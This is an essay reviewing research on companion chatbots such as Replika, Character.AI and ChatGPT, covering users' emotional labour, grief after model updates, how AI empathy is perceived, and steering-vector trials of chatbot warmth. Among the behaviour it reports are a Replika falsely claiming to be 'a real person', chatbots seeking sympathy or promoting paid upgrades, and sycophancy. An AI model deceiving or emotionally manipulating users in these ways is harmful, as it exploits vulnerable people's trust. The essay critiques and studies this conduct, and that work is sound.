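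Liu and Ishfaq say that chatbots can shift relational labour onto users, who then need "emotional self-efficacy", the ability to understand and manage their own emotional needs, to get good support. This is a problem because people often look for support when that ability is failing them. However, the evidence is thin. It rests on a few accounts from an exercise that mostly asked people to imagine a better chatbot, and one of the 17 participants did not use AI at all. Explaining oneself to a friend also takes effort, but the friend may remember next time and may need the same patience in return.

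Some evidence also suggests that these relationships take very little work. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports on the same 16 people and finds that low effort was one of the main attractions. One man called it "instant, immediate, and very easy", and said he never really asked how his companion felt. A woman valued being able to talk without having to validate anybody else's emotions. Several were relieved not to burden their friends.

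Some of the participants who found the relationship easier than human ones also found it demanding. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot first offers an effortless place to talk and later needs the user's attention to stay convincing. Chen and Hiniker's sample fits this sequence loosely. The man who found it so easy and another participant who dictated how each conversation would go both stayed for three months at most, while the woman who had to keep swearing her love had been with her companion for over a year. Sixteen people are too few to establish the pattern, and those who dislike the demands may leave early.

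### Training a better partner

Users of Replika often say that they are "training" it. *Ideal technologies, ideal women* (Depounti, Saukko and Natale, 2022) studied Reddit users who discussed training their Replika girlfriends, and found that these users had in mind both an ideal technology and an ideal woman. *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm* (Pan, Fortunati and Edwards, 2025), a digital ethnography of an early online community of Replika users, found that users put a great deal of thought and feeling into training the chatbot because they imagined the perfect partner it might become.

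Pan and colleagues consider this exploitation of immaterial labour, and argue that "ventriloquism" helps to hide it. Replika is both the user's partner and the channel between the user and the company. Someone who patiently corrects her partner may therefore also be giving the company feedback. Because this feels to her like an intimate conversation, she may be less aware of whom the feedback is for than a customer filling in a questionnaire.

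Whether the company gains anything from a user's corrections depends on what it does with the conversation. They may only change the text that the model reads in her own chats, in which case she has adjusted a product she already uses. If the company uses them to train its models, much as Chai used its users' replies, other customers benefit too. Pan and colleagues' study covers users' perceptions, so it cannot show what Replika's maker does.

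One visible contribution users make to Character.AI is writing characters, which they can publish. By 2025 they had made 18 million, according to Ma and colleagues. Without this writing, the company would have far less to offer. Some creators also use the platform for their own purposes. One toymaker, for example, sells plush toys with matching characters that buyers can talk to.

### The case for unpaid labour

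The argument that internet users work for nothing is older than chatbots. *Free labor* (Terranova, 2000) describes users' labour as "un-waged, sometimes exploited, voluntary", and calls it the most consistent trait of the internet economy. The essay, which *electronic book review* published in a later version as *Free Labor* (2003), begins with America Online (AOL). AOL had about 15,000 volunteers, and in 1999 seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them back wages for hosting its chat rooms. They had enjoyed spending time with other members, and AOL had charged those members for access.

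*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to generative AI by comparing digital labor with housework. Feminists such as Federici objected that describing housework as love kept people from seeing it as work, and the paper argues that the "friendship" of digital platforms hides work in a similar way. The comparison fits companion apps especially well. AOL's volunteers knew there was a company to complain to, but a woman who reassures her chatbot boyfriend every morning thinks of it as love and is unlikely to ask who profits from her time.

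Ma and colleagues resist the conclusion even though they use the word "labour". They say users do this work for their own experience, not for an employer or the platform. On this view, it is consumption or play. Novel readers also suspend disbelief, cry over characters and put up with dull chapters, and nobody thinks the publisher owes them wages.

*From Terranova to Terra Firma*, a critique in an economics journal, questions the idea of "free" or "immaterial" labour, including Hardt and Negri's claim that labour now "functions outside measure". If nobody can measure the labour, it is hard to say how much users lose by doing it unpaid.

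Briziarelli's *The Ideological Reproduction* takes a distinction from Christian Fuchs and Sebastian Sevignani, who use "work" for activity that makes something useful and "labour" only for work under conditions that other people control and profit from. Whether a user's effort counts as labour therefore depends on who gains from it, who directs it and whether the user can stop.

### Gamers, fans and pet owners

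| Activity | Who gains | Who directs it | Can the person stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a video game | The modder, other players and the publisher | The modder | Yes |
| Writing fan fiction | The writer, the readers and sometimes the rights holder | The writer | Yes |
| Caring for a pet | The animal and the owner, along with vets and pet-food firms | The owner, guided by the animal's needs | Only by finding it another home |
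| Caring for a companion chatbot | The company, and the user if she enjoys it | The user, in answer to demands that the company's system generates | Usually, though some find it hard |

Modders, who alter and add to video games, are the best precedent for labour that feels like play. Kücklich calls such labour "playbour", and argues that people overlook the unpaid work because they see modding as leisure. Publishers gain from mods, as when sales of *Fallout 4* rose in 2024 after fans released a free mod that set the game in London. A few modders gain a career, as Minh Le did after creating *Counter-Strike*, but most do not. Welch argues in *The Affectively Necessary Labour of Queer Mods* that companies can exploit the work while players use the results to imagine a less heterosexual world. Enjoyment therefore does not rule out exploitation. Modders do, however, choose their own projects,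 and the people who write characters for Character.AI closely resemble them.

Users who mainly want a story are best compared to fans who write fan fiction. In *New currents*, Heimberger treats Character.AI as a successor to self-insert fan fiction, in which the writer appears alongside a favourite character. Writing such a story can be hard work, but the fan decides what happens in it, and the character never complains when she stays away. Many Character.AI users keep similar control by editing or regenerating replies they dislike.

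Some users stop writing instructions for their chatbots as they grow attached to them. Pang and colleagues report that six participants deleted the standing instructions they had written for their partners, because they wanted independent lovers. One said that even giving him a prompt "felt like bullying him". These users were trying to be fair to the chatbot, but they removed only their own influence over it, since the company's training and settings still shaped what it wrote.

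Pet ownership is the closest comparison to elicited care, because owners respond to needs they did not choose and feel guilty when they neglect them. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and that they would mourn only a pet more. But feeding a hungry dog makes the dog better off, and the pet-food company that profits did not cause the dog to beg for food. As far as anyone knows, reassuring a chatbot benefits no one in this way, and the business that profits also runs the system that generated the request for reassurance.

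Some users find it much harder to stop than others. Of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's research, 13 had conflicts with their companions and seven broke up with them, but five of those seven went back. The woman on Maoxiang compared leaving to taking drugs. A man whose artist friends disapproved of AI lied to them about his companion because he could not give the companion up. Other users left without much trouble. One had started using the app after breaking up with a human partner and deleted it about two months after the break-up. Another lost interest once his exams were over. Several users went back because they were lonely, so a plea from the chatbot was not always the reason. People also return to human partners, and Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who cared enough to post about their relationships.

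### Which users are doing affective labour

The strongest case of affective labour by users is writing a character for others. The company profits from the user's work, and the work produces feelings in other people, which is what Hardt and Negri's definition requires. The woman who received the suicide threat was one of the people such work affected. Users whose conversations train the model also contribute to other people's feelings, though they rarely intend to and cannot see the result. Both groups do free labour in Terranova's sense. The company has much less control over them than AOL had over its chat hosts, and they can usually stop.

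The effort users put into keeping their own relationship with a chatbot believable is harder to count as affective labour. It helps the company keep a subscriber, but the feeling it produces is the user's own. It resembles a reader's effort with a difficult novel.

Elicited care fails the definition for a different reason. A user who reassures a chatbot is trying to do what a nurse does for a patient. But unless the chatbot can feel, there is nobody to reassure, so the user, like the flight attendant who felt deep concern, calms no one.

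That does not make it harmless. Someone who gives to a fake charity doesn't work for the fraudster, but her concern for others makes him richer. The analogy is imperfect because the donor believes in the charity, whereas most users know what a chatbot is. Users who knew still felt guilty, though, and the woman on BIMOBIMO paid to make peace with a boyfriend she knew was artificial.

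## Where the comparison with human service workers fails

Hochschild's account of management fits chatbots well, but the comparison with human service fails when it comes to the worker. A flight attendant gets tired, goes home, and sometimes ignores an instruction. Her employer sees these as problems, but several also protect the passenger.

### Limits that protect customers

A lonely man may ring his bank mostly to talk. The agent may be kind to him for ten minutes, but she has other callers and her shift ends at six, so he has to look for company elsewhere. A companion chatbot never has to end the conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this absence of natural endpoints as one of four potentially harmful traits, although its proposed links between traits and harms are speculative. Laestadius, a researcher who studied nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users, says in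 Scientific American that round-the-clock validation carries "an incredible risk of dependency".

Many of the same users praised Replika for making them feel less alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* counts being able to text at 2 a.m. as part of the "AI advantage". Closing time protects users who could call a relative in the morning, but it does little for those without anyone to call.

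Workers can also refuse. A barman who stops serving a drunk customer costs his employer a sale but may save the customer from an accident. He can refuse even against the owner's wishes, whereas a chatbot's company largely decides what the chatbot refuses.

Bargaining protects customers less directly. When airline unions complained that flights had too few attendants, they were defending their members' working conditions, but more attendants would also have given passengers more attention. Strikes, however, disrupt passengers' travel. The engineers and raters who work on a chatbot can bargain with their employers, but they are not present in its conversations to notice when a customer needs more time.

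Finally, a worker can side with the customer. Woodcock (2019), in *Understanding affective labour*, observes that employers buy the labour of people "whose interests differ from the interests of the organisation". This is a difficulty for managers, but it may also lead an agent to quietly mention a cheaper tariff to a customer. A chatbot might also mention the tariff, even against instructions, but the company can find the error in its records and correct the chatbot's behaviour for all customers at once. Human discretion can also harm customers, since an agent may push the expensive tariff to earn a commission or treat a caller badly because of his accent.

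### Many users and a long memory

A chatbot can serve thousands of people at once for the price of the extra computing. Customers don't have to queue, but the attention they get means less. When a busy nurse sits down with a patient for five minutes, the patient can infer that she thought him worth the time. He can't infer that from a chatbot's prompt reply. A fault in a chatbot's manner can also reach every user, while a rude human agent affects only the people she speaks to.

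A call-centre agent will probably forget most callers within days, whereas a companion app can keep years of a user's confidences and use any of them in its next message. This saves the user from explaining everything again, but it also lets the company tailor its appeals to what the user has confided.

For *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept a journal. After one of them had often pointed out the chatbot's errors, an entry in its diary the next day said that people get confused and forget things too. The researcher took this as an attempt to win sympathy. Another chose a "regular" selfie and received a blurred "romantic" one with a prompt to upgrade. Three academics looking for problems are hardly typical users, but their journals show the same chatbot acting as a companion and promoting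 paid upgrades.

### When the owner changes the chatbot

A company can replace a chatbot's character while keeping its face and its memory of the customer, which no restaurant can do with a waiter. A restaurant can dismiss a customer's favourite waiter overnight, but he still exists, and may say goodbye or turn up at another restaurant.

De Freitas, whose theory of caregiving is discussed in the previous section, studied two such changes with colleagues. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

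In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back, according to Monti and colleagues.

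In the second update, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company had announced the change in advance, and the new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33%. On both forums, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

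Some of the negative posts must come from customers who disliked a worse product, but posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also rose, and annoyance explains those less easily. The researchers measured the language of the posts and did not diagnose anyone. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users are, and De Freitas expects their reactions to be more extreme than the average user's.

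The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a smaller study of protests over the loss of GPT-4o. Between 13% and 17% of posts used the language of grief or attachment, and the share hardly varied with how strongly the writer felt forced to switch. But feeling forced was linked to demands for rights and fair treatment. Some users, including one who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," did not see moving to a competitor as a solution.

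Companies also need this power to repair harmful products. If GPT-5 flattered people less, the update that caused grief also corrected a fault. Users have a stronger complaint about how the changes happen. A waiter who is leaving can say goodbye to customers, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) finds that people who lose companions this way get no closure, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending.

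### One sentence from four speakers

Suppose a man's flight is late while he is trying to reach his father, who has had a stroke. He receives this message: "I'm so sorry. The waiting must be awful, and I'm here if you need me."

A man might hear the same words from a flight attendant beside his seat or from an airline phone agent reading a script. They might also come from a hidden operator typing as "Anna", a woman he believes is real and pays to exchange messages with, or from a companion chatbot that he knows is a program.

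| Speaker | Sincerity | Reciprocity | Deception | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | She may mean it or be acting | His thanks reach her | At most, about her feelings | The airline directs her, but she can do more than it asks |
| Call-centre agent | She didn't choose the words but may mean them | His thanks reach her | At most, about her feelings | Her employer writes the script and times the call |
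| Hidden operator | She may pity him while lying about who she is | His kindness reaches a person he has never heard of | About who is speaking | The firm knows his secrets, and he doesn't know it is involved |
| Chatbot | It has no known feeling to be sincere about | As far as anyone knows, his thanks reach nobody | None, if he knows what it is and it makes no false claims | The company controls the words, the record and the speaker |

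Reading from a script doesn't make the agent insincere. Woodcock, who worked in a call centre, says that workers had to put their own emotions into the script through tone, pace and emphasis. A printed sympathy card can also be sincere, because a friend chose it and posted it. But nobody chose to send the chatbot's sentence to this man. A company that isn't sorry about his father arranged for people like him to receive sentences like it.

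The hidden operator does worst on deception even though she is human, so having a person at the other end is not enough to protect a customer. The deception matters more when the customer has more at stake. In 2009 Woodcock answered questions by text message for a firm that told its workers to pose as an all-knowing artificial intelligence. When customers asked whether it was real, he could treat the question as another chance to be funny. Someone who wanted to know which takeaways were open at 4 a.m. lost little by being wrong about who had answered, but the man who pays to write to Anna could lose a great deal.

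A chatbot can also move towards the operator's position. One of the Replikas in Monti and colleagues' journals claimed to be "a real person in your phone", then agreed under questioning that it was a digital being, though one with emotions. Monti and colleagues argue that Replika invites people to care where reciprocity is "structurally impossible". Their argument is strongest when the user gives something back. It applies less to a man who reads one kind sentence and boards his plane, because he has not tried to start a relationship.

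### Cheerful service chatbots

Experiments can test whether customers notice these differences. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) tested whether cheerfulness helps a service chatbot as it helps human staff. They expected that the chatbot's cheerfulness might improve customers' moods, but might also put customers off because they don't expect a program to have moods.

In the first experiment, 155 students asked an agent for help with an item missing from an order. They knew whether the agent was a person or a chatbot. The agent was either neutral ("I am handling your request today") or "delighted" to handle the request. Cheerfulness raised satisfaction with human agents from 5.86 to 6.57 on a seven-point scale but made no significant difference with chatbots (Mitchell 2023, *Wall Street Journal*).

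In the second experiment, 88 people used either a neutral or a cheerful chatbot for a textbook return. Cheerfulness raised satisfaction from 5.46 to 6.35 among those who wanted a personal, "communal" relationship with a service agent, but lowered it from 6.71 to 6.28 among those who only wanted the job done. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) notes that participants described their orientation after the chat, so the chatbot may have influenced their answers. A third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, supported the explanation that customers can react badly because they don't expect machines to have emotions.

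These experiments used small samples and low-stakes errands, and McGill University's *Bots with feelings* dates them to 2019 and 2020, before today's language models. People may have grown used to chatty software since then, but *AI-chatbots’ positive emotional expression may backfire* (Wu and Li, 2026) still finds that enthusiasm doesn't always help. It reports three experiments based on imagined service scenarios. For customers who weren't feeling very positive, satisfaction rose with the chatbot's enthusiasm up to a point and then fell. Customers already in a fairly good mood were more satisfied the more enthusiastic it was. People often contact customer service because something has gone wrong, so a business that gives its chatbot one cheerful manner for everybody will misjudge many of them.

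### The same reply under a different label

Experiments on comfort can isolate the effect of who people believe is speaking by keeping the words the same. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half the participants believed another person had written theirs.

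Participants in the "human" group rated the replies as more empathic, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.34. This means a randomly chosen person from that group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 usable participants and found a somewhat larger effect, 0.47. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some of Rubin and colleagues' participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

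The label matters less to people reading advice meant for someone else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice written for somebody else, a friend facing a break-up. Half the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, and each was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The label had no significant effect in the first experiment (641 participants). In the second (500 participants), which repeated the label on every page, advice labelled as AI scored lower on overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and on seeming to share the reader's emotions (*d* = 0.21). Whatever the label, GPT-4's texts scored higher than the human ones on overall quality, by 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Somebody reading about a stranger's break-up has less reason to care who wrote the advice than somebody who has just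 described their own.

So people rate AI replies higher for their wording but lower when the replies are labelled as AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the advantage of AI's short empathic replies at 0.55. If Rubin and colleagues' 0.34 is a fair estimate of the labelling penalty, an honestly labelled AI reply should still come out about 0.2 ahead. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but its direction agrees with *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026).

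Participants chose between replies from a deck marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and both labels were true. In the first three studies, people picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points out of seven in the first study. When the human replies came from a selected pool, including some by trained crisis responders, the rating gap shrank to about 0.2 points. Participants only rated replies from the deck they had picked, which may have favoured the AI if they picked it when they were open to it. In the first two studies, they also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. Readers don't necessarily treat five minutes of a nurse's time as better evidence of care than a chatbot's paragraph, even though it may be.

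Most of these studies involve a single written reply. Shi and colleagues instead tested five-minute live conversations in which participants knew whether their partner was an AI or another participant. The researchers first asked each person which partner they wanted, then assigned one at random. The analysis included 944 people. Those who had wanted an AI rated AI partners 0.72 points higher on empathy than human partners. Those who had wanted a human did not rate AI partners significantly higher on empathy, although they were more satisfied with them.

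Even so, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI chose AI for a future conversation, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. People who talked to a human found their partner much less judgemental than they had expected (*d* = 1.02). Someone who has such conversations only with chatbots would never discover this. But the human listeners were untrained strangers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend or an experienced nurse.

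### Scripted and one-sided humans

A defender of chatbots can reply that human service is scripted and one-sided too. Woodcock describes how the sandwich chain Pret à Manger once listed 17 behaviours it discouraged, 18 it encouraged and 17 it called "Pret Perfect!". Assessors posed as customers, and their reports decided whether all the shop's staff got a bonus. Staff might therefore have smiled warmly at a customer only because he looked like an assessor. The interaction is also one-sided, since customers don't usually ask the people serving them how their day has been.

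The reply is right about many encounters. A customer who wants a refund or a sandwich loses little if nobody means the greeting, and a chatbot that answers at once may serve them better than a tired worker following a script.

But a call-centre agent has some room to depart from her script, for example when a caller starts to cry. Chatbots also vary their words, although *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models consistently follow a well-liked template built from tactics such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing it. The more important difference is that when an agent abandons her script, the caller hears somebody other than the company. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) studies a Reddit forum where Replika users distinguish their companion's informal voice, including its slang and typing errors,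 from the formal scripts that certain words trigger. They teach one another to avoid the scripts and reach the "real" Replika, but Replika's maker supplies both voices.

One-sidedness also matters more the longer a relationship lasts. A passenger could ask about a flight attendant's life, and she could answer or decline to. If he never asks during a two-hour flight, it hardly matters. But over a year of daily conversation, most people would expect a friend to need something from them, and to be better off when they provided it.

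### The claim that no worker is hurt

Replacing an attendant with a chatbot removes a worker who could burn out or become estranged from their feelings, but raters and hidden operators can still suffer. The chatbot could also suffer if it has feelings. *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, an article in Business Standard from October 2026, reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The company has banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

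No accepted test can settle the disagreement. If Suleyman is right, there is still nobody to receive a user's kindness to a companion. If he is wrong, there might be somebody, but they would be working without pay, rest or any way to leave, and the company could rewrite their character overnight.

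## Whether the good feeling is itself the harm

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every evening and goes to bed calmer than he otherwise would. He knows it is a program, and it has never claimed to be anything else. Anyone who thinks these conversations harm him has to identify the harm.

Some critics object to the comfort itself, because it comes from a chatbot that does not care about the user. Others consider the comfort a benefit and worry only about how a company might use it. A group of experimenters worries about people who keep wanting a chatbot after they have begun to enjoy it less. Some clinical researchers think that claims about attachment and addiction go beyond the evidence.

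### Comfort without anyone who cares

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as making a friend, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to have friends as well as the feeling of having them. If the widower wants somebody to care how his day went, a chatbot doesn't fulfil that wish, even if he sleeps well. A more convincing chatbot wouldn't help, because it would improve only the feeling.

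The psychologist Sherry Turkle has long worried about such "pretend empathy". Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, describes interviews with parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the computer or phone. That mistake could matter later for a child, but the widower has not made it, so the objection cannot depend on a false belief.

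Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, offer a way to do that. They borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. Someone on a glass floor above a canyon can believe it is safe and still tremble. Similarly, the widower can know that nobody is there and still respond as if somebody were.

Muldoon and Parke take their main idea from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it. Berlant's examples included the American dream. Muldoon and Parke define cruel companionship as a similar attachment to an AI companion, which promises intimacy but cannot return it, and which may deepen the isolation it seemed to relieve.

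They describe several ways this happens. Constant affirmation teaches users to rely on the app to manage their moods, which makes leaving harder. Control is one-sided, because only the user can get hurt, while the developer can change the character, the rules and the prices without asking. And time with an undemanding companion may replace the harder work of human relationships, a claim that the next section examines.

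Muldoon and Parke see a conflict of interest they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Users want to feel less lonely, but a company earns more from users who depend on it, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They reproduce advertisements for Replika and accuse its maker, Luka, of targeting lonely men and people who suffered trauma in childhood. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times that with advertising. At those rates, a person who talked for an hour a day would bring in about $11 a year now and $55 with advertising.

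Muldoon and Parke also argue that companies now use these apps to sell individuals a substitute for the mental health care and community services that governments have cut. They compare the result to what Berlant called an impasse, in which people get just enough comfort to cope but nothing changes. They argue that stereotypes make the apps more persuasive. Many companions resemble an obliging wife who gives care and asks for none, and some subscriptions sell intimacy in stages. Companies also sell race as a feature. Meta presented one AI persona as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2", which let users encounter a racial identity without any of the responsibilities of a real relationship.

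The theory combines two complaints, that the chatbot doesn't care about the user and that the company has a financial motive to keep him lonely, and either can be true without the other. A charity's chatbot would care about the widower no more than a company's does, but the charity would have no reason to keep him lonely. A firm like the one that employed Asia has the same financial motive as Luka, although real people type its messages. Whether an attachment is "cruel" also depends on the user. In Berlant's sense, it is cruel only if it blocks something better, and a housebound man whose friends have died may have nothing better within reach. Muldoon and Parke allow for this when they write that the dynamics don't affect every user. Their evidence is mostly advertisements, business models and other people's studies, which can make the mechanism plausible but cannot show how often it operates.

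They also leave out general assistants, reasoning that the companies behind them have different financial incentives. But in the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who used AI for companionship or support used a general assistant.

A chatbot also offers more than an illusion. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares conversations with chatbots to what fifty years of research has found in close relationships. A person and a chatbot influence each other and talk often about many things, and the person can feel supported and find opportunities to grow. The widower may think of a better way to talk to his daughter, which would be a real benefit even though the chatbot's sympathy was an illusion.

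### The comfort as a benefit

On the opposing view, relief from distress is good for a person whatever its source. The relief aspirin gives is no less good because aspirin can't care about the person taking it. Nozick's machine takes over a whole life, whereas the widower spends half an hour a day with his chatbot and can spend the rest of the day with people.

The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar defends a view of this kind in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*. She asks about an independent, healthy adult who has an emotional relationship with a machine in addition to human ones. Critics, she says, usually imagine a machine that replaces people, or one that somebody misuses to exploit a vulnerable person. She considers the charges that the healthy adult deceives himself, that the relationship isn't mutual and that it encourages moral neglect, and finds each weaker than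 it first appears.

Her choice of case makes her argument stronger but narrower. Many people turn to companion chatbots because they lack human company, and misuse can't be set aside when a firm trains its chatbot to keep users coming back.

Experiments support the claim that chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, the companion continued to reduce loneliness over a week. Users' sense of being heard explained the reduction better than the chatbot's competence did. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a result of this kind as a reason to think companions could reduce loneliness on a large scale.

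Some users also report help with much more serious distress. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. De Freitas notes that thirty of the students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Even if only a few of the thirty were right, that would be a very large benefit. But the survey had no comparison group, and it recruited people who used the app, so students whom the app had failed were less likely to take part.

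A longer experiment was less favourable. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups. The first group texted with a randomly chosen new student, the second talked daily to a chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, and the third wrote one sentence a day about their day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and those who used the chatbot did no better than those who kept the diary.

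The two sets of results are compatible. A conversation can relieve loneliness that evening without reducing the general loneliness that a questionnaire measures two weeks later. Li's result fits the view that comfort lacks something when nobody cares, but a simpler explanation is also possible, since the other student lived on the same campus and might have become a friend. The trial gives no sign that the chatbot did harm, since its users ended up no lonelier than the diary writers.

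### Wanting more while enjoying less

Kirk and colleagues designed their trials around a distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. On this view, the widower is fine while he enjoys the conversations, but in trouble if his urge to have them grows as his enjoyment fades. The view relies on users' own reports, so it requires no judgement about whether a chatbot can care.

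To test it, the researchers needed to control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. A written instruction is an unreliable way to do this, because users can talk a model out of it. They changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers before it produces each word. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added a multiple of it to the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers:

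$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $+1$ it is at its most personal and affectionate, and at $-1$ it is cold and formal. The trials used five versions in that range.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, for a total of 3,534. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of past chats. The table compares the warm versions ($\lambda$ above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

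| What people reported | Warm minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions |
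| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Compared with answers before the trial |

The gap in engagement closed because people tired slightly of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more, by about the same amount. Meanwhile, sadness at parting increased. Kirk and colleagues accept that this pattern would be normal in a good friendship, where excitement fades as attachment deepens. But they are worried because people also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

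More warmth did not always have more effect. Kirk and colleagues fitted a dose-response curve, which pharmacologists use to relate the amount of a drug to its effect:

$$y(\lambda) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\lambda + \beta_2\lambda^2 + \beta_3\lambda^3$$

For liking and attachment, $\beta_1$ was positive and the other two slopes were negative. At low doses the $\beta_1$ term dominates and the curve rises, but the squared and cubed terms grow faster as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and pull the curve down. With invented values of 6, −3 and −4, the outcome would rise by 1.75 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, then fall to 1 point below its starting level at $\lambda = 1$. Engagement and attachment in the trial were also highest at about 0.5, and people seem to have found the most effusive version off-putting.

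The median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were already on the rising part of the curve, where somewhat more warmth would have made people more attached to them.

The good feeling brought no lasting gain. Warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones just after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being into two scores. The estimated effect of warmth was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect unlikely in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

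Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals, and found that 23.0% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Sorting people by whether two measures rose or fell would put some of them in this group by chance, so the randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones.

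These trials are the best evidence for the view that the harm lies in continuing to want the chatbot after the enjoyment fades, but they show only the start of such a pattern. Participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so nobody could show a growing desire by coming back more often. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been the ordinary sadness people feel when something enjoyable ends. When the researchers offered everyone the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye, 44% accepted, but on average the warm versions did not get more goodbyes than the cold ones.

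Comparing warm and cold chatbots also cannot show what would have happened over a month without any chatbot, because both groups used one. The people who had only one conversation are closer to a group without a chatbot, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

Wanting without much liking is not always a problem either. A son may feel he has to visit his difficult father every Sunday, enjoy it less each year and still be right to go, because the visits do his father good. The widower's evenings with a chatbot do nobody else any good, as far as anyone knows, so if he stops enjoying them and they don't help him, little justifies the time he spends on them.

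### Who ends up lonelier

The trials lasted only four weeks, and most participants had not sought out a companion. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users, who had chosen the product. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger for people who used chatbots intensively for companionship and for those who shared a lot about themselves with chatbots. Overall, though, people who used chatbots intensively reported higher well-being.

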